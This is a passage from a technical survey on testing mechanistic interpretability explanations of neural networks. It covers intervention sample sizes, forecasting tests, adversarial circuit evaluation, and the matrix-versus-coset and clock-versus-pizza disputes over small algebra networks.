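Here P_a(θ) is the distribution of results when the researcher performs action a, and w_a is the share of trials spent on that action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a method that is sure to assert this claim, and asserts false claims with probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

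Suppose we want to show that P feeds the output in the two-path example, and the only alternative is a network without the path through P. Both networks output x, so D* is zero for any experiment that only varies x. Now suppose we can also set P, and 10% of our readings of the output are wrong. Setting P to 1 when x is 0 makes the real network output 1 and the alternative output 0. One such trial gives a divergence of 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76, so the minimum number of trials at α = 5% is 3.00/1.76, or about 1.7. Setting P to 0 when x is 1 gives no information, because Q keeps the output at 1 in both networks.

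For circuits, He and colleagues ask how many attention heads are needed to carry the answer. They swap sets of heads between prompts with different answers and record how often the model switches to the source prompt's answer. A set is sufficient if its success rate exceeds a threshold, often 90%. The number of interventions needed to show this rises steeply as the success rate gets closer to the threshold. By their formula, a set with a success rate of 95% needs at least about 180 interventions, and one with a rate of 91% needs at least about 5,200.

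He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed and scored between 91% and 99% on IOI. The smallest sufficient set of heads had one head in two of the runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient and the smallest set they found had five heads. Runs with nearly the same accuracy often needed different numbers of heads, so an explanation that is right for one run can be wrong for another.

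Small samples can also make false claims look true. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, success rates estimated from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and rates estimated from 2,000 prompts still supported it 16% of the time. He and colleagues' sequential test, which keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials. In seven larger language models, it confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each.

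Most of those claims had the form "some set of at most k heads is sufficient", and one example is enough to prove such a claim. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes far more work. It took about 1,000 interventions to rule out each head on its own in a model, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. Neither finding a sufficient set nor ruling out smaller ones shows that the set is unique.

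Sometimes, however, only one set of components is sufficient. He and colleagues checked every pair of heads in five retrained versions of GPT-2 small and found exactly one sufficient pair in each. Their test is stricter than running a circuit alone, because the rest of the network keeps processing the original prompt and can counteract the change. In the two-path example, swapping P or Q alone succeeds on only half of the input pairs whose base and source differ. With a threshold of 90%, the only sufficient set is P and Q together, so explanations A and B both fail. At 40%, either node is sufficient by itself, and A and B tie again.

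## Prediction of behaviour not used to build the explanation

Two explanations that fit every result so far may still disagree about new results. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which a model translates English into Spanish and one of its neurons makes it choose the masculine "el". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One researcher says that the neuron detects doctors, which would make the model biased, and another says that it detects men. The two explanations fit the training data equally well but make opposite predictions for a sentence about a female doctor.

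Downstream prediction tests each explanation on cases that were not used to build it. These can involve new inputs, a new intervention, an edit to the model or further training. Researchers must use each explanation to predict what the model will do in these cases before anyone looks at the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets the same standard for scientific mechanisms in general, and adds that when several mechanisms fit the observations equally well, the next step is to design an intervention that distinguishes between them.

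### How to score forecasts

The simplest score is the error rate, the share of forecasts that turn out wrong. If the explanations give probabilities, we can use the log score,

L = −(1/n) Σ ln q(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is what the model did in case i and q(yᵢ) is the probability that the explanation gave to it. Lower is better, and a forecast made with complete certainty that turns out wrong makes the score infinite.

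In the two-path network, explanation A (the path through P) and explanation B (the path through Q) score equally on faithfulness and IIA, but they make different predictions for a new kind of input that leaves Q stuck at 1 while P still copies x. A predicts that the network will output x, and B predicts 1. The network outputs max(x, 1), which is always 1, so B is always right and A is right half the time.

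If each explanation's forecasts are given a probability of 90%, B's log score is 0.11 and A's is 1.20. Giving both outcomes a probability of 50% would score 0.69. A's forecasts are right as often as a coin toss, but its log score is worse because its wrong forecasts were also given 90%.

As with interchange interventions, only cases where the predictions differ can distinguish two explanations, because identical predictions add the same amount to both scores. Here A and B differ only when x is 0. If we mix ten of the new inputs (five with x at 0) into 1,000 ordinary ones, A is right 99.5% of the time and B 100%, so they look almost equally good. On the five inputs where they disagree, A is right 0% of the time and B 100%. It therefore makes sense to find the disagreements first and run the experiments on those inputs.

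The choice of new input also decides who wins:

| New kind of input | A forecasts | B forecasts | Network | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q stuck at 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Q stuck at 0 | x | 0 | x | 100% | 50% |
| P stuck at 1 | 1 | x | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| P stuck at 0 | 0 | x | x | 50% | 100% |

Over all four kinds of input, A and B tie again at 75%, and the explanation with both paths is right every time. The first row shows that B predicts behaviour on that kind of input better than A does, but B is still false as an account of the network.

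### Worst-case tests of published circuits

Researchers can run a circuit, so its output is a definite prediction of the model's behaviour. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits gave the worst predictions. Two were the GPT-2 small circuits for IOI and Greater-Than. The third came from a four-layer model and covers the task of naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

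They ran each circuit with resample ablation on a million pairs of inputs, using one input as the prompt and the other as the source of replacement values. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is the average log score lost by forecasting with the circuit's probabilities instead of the model's own. The main test allowed any pairing, while the "matched" test required the two sentences of an IOI pair to share the same place and object, as in the original study.

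| Circuit | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Worst, matched | Worst, any pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 5.31 |

If the model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 8.83 means that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 1 in 7,000. These failures are rare, but they happen on ordinary sentences. In one sentence, Jacob gave a necklace to somebody and the answer was "Stephen", but the IOI circuit predicted "Jacob" with high confidence. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its top answer was a permissible year in all ten of its worst matched cases.

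The figures for unrestricted pairing are harder to trust. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer was the right name. That should keep the divergence fairly small, but the recorded values are above 13. The same mismatch appears for Greater-Than. The figures may include earlier positions in the sentence, where the two inputs also differ.

Some failures may also come from the replacement values rather than from a gap in the circuit. In three of the ten worst matched IOI pairs, the second sentence contained the name that the circuit wrongly gave. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs used the same replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit answered "file" in all seven.

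uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly with romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in those contexts. This is a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results. The dataset had only eight objects, and four of the ten worst unrestricted pairs involved a basketball. It does make a forecast, though: the circuit should also fail on romantic objects that weren't in the dataset.

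They also calculated how many samples a worst-case claim needs. For example, to be 95% confident of an upper limit on the 95th percentile, a researcher can take 1,282 independent pairs and use the value at the sample's 96th percentile. Limits on rarer failures need many more pairs, and no such sample can rule out a worse input that it missed.

Shi and colleagues later ran a formal test of whether a circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input, along with strict tests of localisation and minimality. Circuits that people had built into a model by hand did well. Among circuits found in trained models, one that continues repeated sequences passed two of the three tests, and the docstring circuit passed one. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the manual IOI circuit predicts GPT-2 small's behaviour poorly on the prompts that the model gets wrong.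 *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites the uneven results as a reason for varying the inputs used to find circuits and for testing whether the circuits transfer.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. This gives a smaller model whose predictions we can compare with the original's. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* for two-layer transformers that complete strings of nested brackets. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The transformers closed brackets almost perfectly even in arrangements they had never seen, and were right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

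Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent bracket that is still open. When they kept only four dimensions of the activations that determine where this layer attends, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, it often failed where the original succeeded. A different simplification, which made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, was faithful on unfamiliar arrangements but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

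Two researchers who relied on these simplifications would have agreed on familiar data. The second would have predicted the model's behaviour better on new arrangements. Both would have been wrong about deeper nesting, one too pessimistic about the model and the other too optimistic.

The pessimistic errors probably arise because the largest directions in a network's activations don't always carry all the information the network uses. In a demonstration from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping only two directions preserved an easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on a harder one, which needed at least four, at chance. If familiar inputs require only the easy feature, testing on them won't reveal the loss of the harder one.

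The gap also appeared in transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was simplifying a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code, which reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so a change in the data doesn't always expose a bad simplification. The models were small, and the experiments simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

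### Circuit stability as a forecast

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses circuits to predict where a model will fail. The paper divides a task into subtasks and scores every edge by how much ablating it changes performance on each subtask. It then compares pairs of subtasks by the rank correlation of their edge scores. A model is ε-stable if the average correlation between randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε for every division considered. The rationale is that a model with one general method should use the same circuit for every subtask.

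The largest test covered addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from sums with the longer number second. If the model could swap the numbers, it would need only one circuit for both orders. The separate groups therefore suggest that its accuracy should depend on the order. Accuracy did differ between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

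The second test used logical expressions in another small model, phi-1.5. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value. But the model used a different circuit when brackets were present, and its performance fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed again, but performance stayed about the same. The paper counts both results as successes, because a good model should treat the two forms differently when brackets can change the value, as they can with "and".

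This makes it hard to say how much of the forecast comes from the circuits. A change of circuit counts as a warning in one case and a good sign in the other, and we decide which by using knowledge of logic. The study also compares stability with performance on the same subtasks, without scoring forecasts on new ones. Low stability might even be a result of poor performance rather than a cause, because edge scores are changes in performance and may become noisier, and less similar across subtasks, where the model does badly.

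In a third test, on statements about sports, asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step improved both stability and accuracy. The subtasks in this test were random fifths of one dataset, so stability measured how much the edge scores varied from sample to sample. A stricter study would fix the threshold in advance, forecast accuracy on unseen subtasks, and compare those forecasts with a simple rule such as "longer sums are harder".

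### Scores for forecasts from a proposed algorithm

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ran a comparison of this kind. They used known explanations to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new currency symbol. Their best method works as follows:

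1. Choose a variable from the proposed algorithm and find the directions that carry it, using DAS.
2. Swap the variable's value on the new input into runs on several familiar inputs that the model gets right.
3. Measure how strongly the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. The stronger the match, the more likely it is that the model answered the new input correctly.

The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Neither baseline uses the explanation. One is the model's own confidence (the best of several versions), and the other is a classifier applied to the activations at the end of the prompt.

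| Task and change | Explanation | Confidence | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Is a price in a given range, new currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction, length increased | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

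The method was best on eight of ten such tests. Its lead was largest on IOI and prices, where researchers understand the algorithm well. It was smaller on the exam, where the explanation covers only the multiple-choice format and not the law or algebra in the questions. We would expect this pattern if the method's lead came from the explanation.

However, the method has to run the model on the new input first, so it checks an answer the model has already produced rather than forecasting from the explanation alone. It also estimates only whether the answer is right, and two explanations could agree that an answer will be wrong but predict different wrong answers.

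Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with IIA. On familiar inputs, directions with a higher IIA generally gave better forecasts, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some directions in early layers had a high IIA but were poor at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. When two proposed locations for a variable tie on IIA, they recommend choosing the one that gives better forecasts.

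### Explanations that don't give a forecast

Many published explanations are too informal to yield a definite prediction. Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods, and none was rated higher than "maybe" for prediction. The IOI algorithm, for example, does not mention the object being given. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took this to mean that the object makes no difference, which justified their unrestricted pairings. A defender of the circuit could reply that the explanation was meant to cover only sentences like the original ones.

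Either position is reasonable, but whoever defends the explanation has to choose one before seeing the results. An explanation that claims to cover every input is wrong if it fails on some. One with a narrower scope can still be correct if the failures fall outside that scope, but it explains less. Two explanations with different scopes can be compared only on inputs where both apply, and it's worth reporting what share of the test set those inputs make up.

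*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make vague claims testable. The researcher states the operation a part performs, then derives where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. This helps because many accounts of a part agree that damaging it will hurt performance, but they are less likely to agree on everything the damage should leave unchanged.

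Running the circuit requires no interpretation, but the forecast then also depends on the replacement values, as the answers of "file" show. An explanation precise enough to prove a bound on the network's accuracy would avoid both problems, but such proofs have so far worked mainly for very small networks.

### Forecasts that owe little to the explanation

A forecaster who knows a lot about language models may predict well with any explanation, or with none. To correct for this, an evaluator can also score a baseline forecaster who has the same information except the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the improvement. When Q is stuck at 1, a baseline forecaster who knows only that the network normally copies x will forecast x and be right half the time. Explanation A leads to the same forecast, so it adds nothing, while B adds 50 percentage points.

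If people or language models derive the forecasts, the same forecaster should work from both explanations, preferably without knowing which one the author favours. The forecaster's outside knowledge then helps both explanations, but it can still hide a difference between them, because a good forecaster may correct a bad explanation without saying so.

### Wrong mechanisms that predict well

A barometer forecasts the weather without producing it, as *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found something similar inside neural networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid, using data that fit two different rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets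 to nest properly. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar data, so only strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting could reveal which rule a model had learned.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where too many brackets had already closed. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and predictions that used the attention patterns as well as the training settings were better than those that used the settings alone.

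When Li and colleagues forced all the heads in a model to spread their attention evenly, models with the most common type of these heads applied the nesting rule *more* often to the new strings. Models with a rarer type applied it less often, as expected if these heads carry out the rule. That explanation is therefore wrong for the most common type, which is a sign that a model has learned the rule but makes the model apply it less often.

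Li and colleagues argue that any reliable sign is good enough for some purposes, such as predicting how a model will treat unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the sign is part of the mechanism. They also question whether ablation should be the final test. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. A part that looks unimportant on familiar data can therefore matter a great deal elsewhere.

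But a sign can stop working when somebody changes the model. A developer who disabled the common heads to remove the nesting rule, believing they carried it out, would have strengthened it instead. Forecasts about interventions and edits can catch this kind of mistake, so the test should include them along with new inputs. The sign also comes from comparing hundreds of trained models. Two researchers who disagree about a single large model don't have such a population, so they can't find out whether a pattern is part of the mechanism or only tends to accompany it.

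## Two disputes about how small networks do algebra

Small networks trained on algebra offer an unusually good test of rival explanations because mathematicians understand the task completely and researchers can run the network on every possible input. Two disputes about such networks are well documented. The first concerns networks that combine permutations. Lan and colleagues cite this dispute in calling for auditable explanations, and a later team found structure that both sides had missed. The second concerns networks that add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, and the answer depends on how abstractly we describe the computation.

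### Combining permutations

A permutation of five cups in places 1 to 5 is an instruction for rearranging them, such as "swap the cups in places 1 and 5 and leave the rest". There are 120 permutations, including the one that moves nothing. Carrying out one after another has the same effect as a single permutation, and every permutation can be undone. Mathematicians call a collection of operations with these properties a group, and this one is S₅.

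The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to name the one that results from doing y first and then x, written xy. With 120 choices for each, there are 14,400 possible inputs. The network has a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons, and scores each candidate answer z by

f(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Neuron i adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y. ReLU replaces a negative total with zero, and the weight uᵢ(z) determines how much the result raises or lowers the score of z. Training sets all these numbers, and the dispute is about how to interpret them.

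### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. We can write any permutation as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a cup moves from the column's place to the row's place. Multiplying two grids gives the grid of the combined permutation. The sum of a grid's diagonal, called its trace, counts the cups that stay where they are, so it is largest for the permutation that moves nothing. This suggests an algorithm:

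1. Turn x and y into matrices.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of xy.
3. For each candidate z, multiply by the matrix that undoes z and take the trace. The trace is largest when undoing z exactly cancels xy, which happens only when z is the right answer.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a more compact, 4 × 4 version of these matrices, known as the standard representation. It also used the sign of each permutation, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

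They had four kinds of evidence. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number the two representations need (16 + 1). They could recover the matrices of xy almost perfectly from the hidden layer. Finally, removing the part of the hidden layer that carried the standard matrix of xy raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts for x and y alone made no difference. These results show that the hidden layer contains the product, but not how neurons that can only add and discard negative totals multiply matrices.

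Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. In their account, each neuron helps rule out one possible move of one cup. The table adapts their worked example, a neuron that checks whether xy moves the cup in place 5 to place 1.

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
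| Input from y, if y moves the cup from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from x, if x moves the cup from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose y moves the cup from place 5 to place 2, and x moves the cup in place 2 to place 1. The inputs are −2 and 2, which cancel. This happens only when the two intermediate places match, which is exactly when xy takes the cup from 5 to 1. Any other total means xy puts that cup somewhere else, so the network can raise the scores of the other answers. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed detects them. There are 25 questions of this form, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together their answers identify any permutation.

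The 24 permutations that keep the cup in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group within S₅. The 24 that move the cup in place 5 to place 1 form a coset of that subgroup, which means we get them by combining each member of the subgroup with one fixed permutation. The network also uses other subgroups in the same way.

Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varies among permutations in the same coset. In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, the inputs of more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within a coset. Deleting the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects.

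They also argued that the matrix account couldn't explain their results. The output weights of neurons that tracked the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of closely related subgroups, even though these neurons often used the same matrices. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

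Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The trace in the matrix algorithm counts the cups that xy and z send to the same place. The coset algorithm effectively counts the cosets that xy and z have in common. For the 25 cosets above, the two counts are equal, so we can't tell which algorithm produced scores that follow the trace.

### What both accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined how the neurons fit together. They found that the matrices in these networks act on a small set of vectors only by shuffling them. For the standard representation, the set has five vectors, one for each place. The network projects these vectors onto a single direction, which gives each place k a number, n(k).

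The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table are one possible choice. The coset account would allow each neuron to have its own numbers. Wu and colleagues found that, in networks that fit their explanation, all the neurons for a set of vectors use the same numbers, that there is a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of places, and that the pairs have equal weight. Adding up the neurons then gives, apart from a constant and an overall scale,

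f(z) = −Σⱼ max(0, n(x⁻¹z(j)) − n(y(j))).

Here j runs over the five places, y(j) is where y sends the cup in place j, and x⁻¹z(j) is where that cup ends up if we apply z and then undo x. If z is the right answer, undoing x leaves just y, so every difference is zero and the score is zero. If z is wrong, the formula compares the same five numbers in two different orders, so at least one difference is positive and the score is negative. With the numbers in the table, every wrong answer scores −2 or less.

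This explains why each earlier account was partly right. Chughtai and colleagues correctly observed that each neuron's weights are combinations of entries from one type of matrix, and Stander and colleagues that each neuron's inputs are nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of input weights has both properties exactly when it comes from projecting a shuffled set of vectors. Neither property alone is enough, and even both together don't determine how different neurons combine.

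The new account also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard four-dimensional representation far more often than the other one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the choice to be more or less arbitrary. The smallest set of vectors that the standard matrices shuffle has five members, which requires 25 neurons. For the other representation, the smallest set has ten members and requires 100 neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those with smaller sets.

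This undermines the matrix account more than the coset account. The formula compares numbers and does not require multiplying two matrices, so these networks do not use the second step of the matrix algorithm to reach their answers. The coset account's description of the neurons is correct but incomplete, and one could reasonably call the new explanation a completed version of it.

### Explanations as proofs

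To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. We can always find a network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 inputs, which requires no understanding. An explanation should make it possible to guarantee some level of accuracy with less work. They call such a guarantee a compact proof, following earlier work by Gross and others. The program has four steps:

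1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network's right answer beats its best wrong answer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must get these right.

The program must be valid whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can lower the guarantee but never raise it above the true accuracy.

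In the two-path example, a program based on explanation A may assume that P copies x, but it has to allow for either value of Q. When x is 1, P alone guarantees the right output. When x is 0, a 1 in Q would spoil it, so the program can't count that input. It proves an accuracy of at least 50%, and so does a program based on B. A program that uses both paths proves 100%. Zero ablation had made A and B look perfect, but a proof has to allow for the worst value of Q. (With only two inputs, of course, the proof saves no time.)

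Symmetry reduces the computation needed for the permutation networks. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it. They trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared three programs.

| Program | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
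| Shuffled vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Shuffled vectors, the 55% of networks that fit | 91.7% | not reported separately |

Few networks had a guarantee near the 50.4% average, because most guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%. The 55% of networks that fit had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which alone accounts for the overall average, so the rest contributed almost nothing.

Those networks failed to fit the explanation in one or both of two ways. In some, the direction that gives each place its number varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some of the 25 or more pairs had no neuron. All the networks were still 100% accurate, and Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the ones that don't fit solve the task. The explanation does about as well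 on permutations of four objects, where 48% of networks don't fit, but worse on the even permutations of five objects, where 78% don't.

The table has no row for the matrix account. Wu and colleagues describe no program for it, presumably because one can't build an idealised network from an account that doesn't specify how the neurons multiply matrices.

### Why interventions missed the gap

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account with interventions as well as correlations. They had changed the networks in several ways, and the results matched the predictions they had made from the account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the group these numbers form are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so a coset algorithm is impossible.

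| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention has the same kind of effect on both tasks. The most striking result for the coset account had been that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the networks' loss from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues considered this result strange and not predicted by the matrix account. But the same change also reduced the loss in the addition networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in the shuffled-vector formula the t/2 terms cancel across neurons. Using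 |t| therefore doubles the useful part of the signal, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

The interventions were a fair test of whether the coset account was wrong, and it passed. But they provide little support for it, because networks that work differently pass the same test. A better intervention would have been one for which the accounts predict different results, such as giving one neuron a different set of numbers that still cancel on the right coset. That changes nothing important in the coset description, but the shuffled-vector formula no longer holds exactly.

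### How much a failed proof tells us

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account scored 0% on every network, even though it makes true and nontrivial claims about them. Its idealised networks had positive margins, but these were smaller than the limit on how far the real networks' scores could differ from the idealised ones. That limit comes from rough inequalities that a more careful program might improve.

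Translating prose into a program also requires decisions that the original paper didn't make. Stander and colleagues never mention the bias term, although their networks have one, and Wu and colleagues set it to zero in the idealised network. Since the real biases were large, this alone would have ruined the guarantee, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias to give the coset account a fairer chance. They had to choose output weights too. The account requires only that these be smaller on the coset than elsewhere, so their program averaged the weights outside the coset and assumed the least favourable activations. Someone who believed in the coset account might have made different choices, so it would be useful if competing teams wrote, or at least approved, the programs for their own explanations.

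The successful proofs also have limits. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time it takes to find the vectors and assign neurons to them. This step was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. Choosing the best run can't produce a false guarantee, but it makes the explanation look easier to apply than it is. The explanation also failed to give a meaningful limit on the networks' loss, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A tight guarantee shows that an explanation accounts for the network's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out other explanations that could do the same.

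### Clock and pizza

The second dispute is about networks that add modulo a fixed number. Nanda and others had found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They confirmed this "clock" algorithm in one transformer but found a different algorithm, which they call "pizza", in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform.

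Both algorithms start by placing each number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The value of k determines the order of the numbers around the circle, and a network normally uses several circles with different values of k.

The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates. By a standard identity, cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb equals cos w(a + b), and a similar formula gives the sine. The network now has the point for a + b, and scores each candidate c by how close it lies to that point:

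clock score = cos w(a + b − c).

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 (on a 12-hour clock), and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on. As 2 and 8 are on opposite sides, it has to ignore the direction along the line, which it can do by taking absolute values. ReLU neurons can easily compute these, whereas multiplication is hard for them. The result is

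pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. This is a weakness, because all opposite pairs share that midpoint. On the clock face, for example, 11 + 5 and 12 + 6 have the same midpoint but different answers. There are no exact opposites among 59 numbers, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to classify, and the network needs other circles to get them right.

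Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity asks whether a small change to the first input's point affects a score in the same way as the same change to the second's. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, and it should be close to 1 for pizza, which only uses the midpoint. Distance irrelevance looks at the scores of right answers and asks how much they vary when the difference between the inputs stays the same:

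q = (average standard deviation among pairs with equal a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

If the difference determines the score, as in the pizza formula, q is close to 0.

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Gradient symmetricity is less informative than distance irrelevance. Uniform attention sends both inputs through the same weights and adds the results, so the symmetry is largely built into the pizza network whatever it learns. Distance irrelevance depends more on what the network has learned, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as the decisive sign of the pizza algorithm. They also isolated single circles in the pizza network and compared its scores with each formula, finding that the pizza formula explained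 99% of the variation and the clock formula 75%.

The choice of algorithm depends on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers in which attention ranged from uniform to fully learned. The networks mostly used the pizza algorithm when attention was close to uniform and the clock algorithm when it was largely learned, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher level of learned attention. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used clock on some circles and pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles at all, so neither explanation applies to most of them.

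### When a pizza network looks like a clock

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the neurons in uniform-attention networks produce the pizza score. Each neuron has an angle φ, and its contribution is like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the rectangles approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c),

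with φ running once around the circle. In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons was within 3% to 5% of the integral, although the error they could guarantee without checking every input was 48% to 70%.

They then compared the scores with both formulas. The pizza formula fitted the part of the scores that comes from absolute values better than the clock formula did (R² of 0.99 against 0.85). Puzzlingly, the clock formula fitted the scores of the whole network better than the pizza formula did (0.98 against 0.86).

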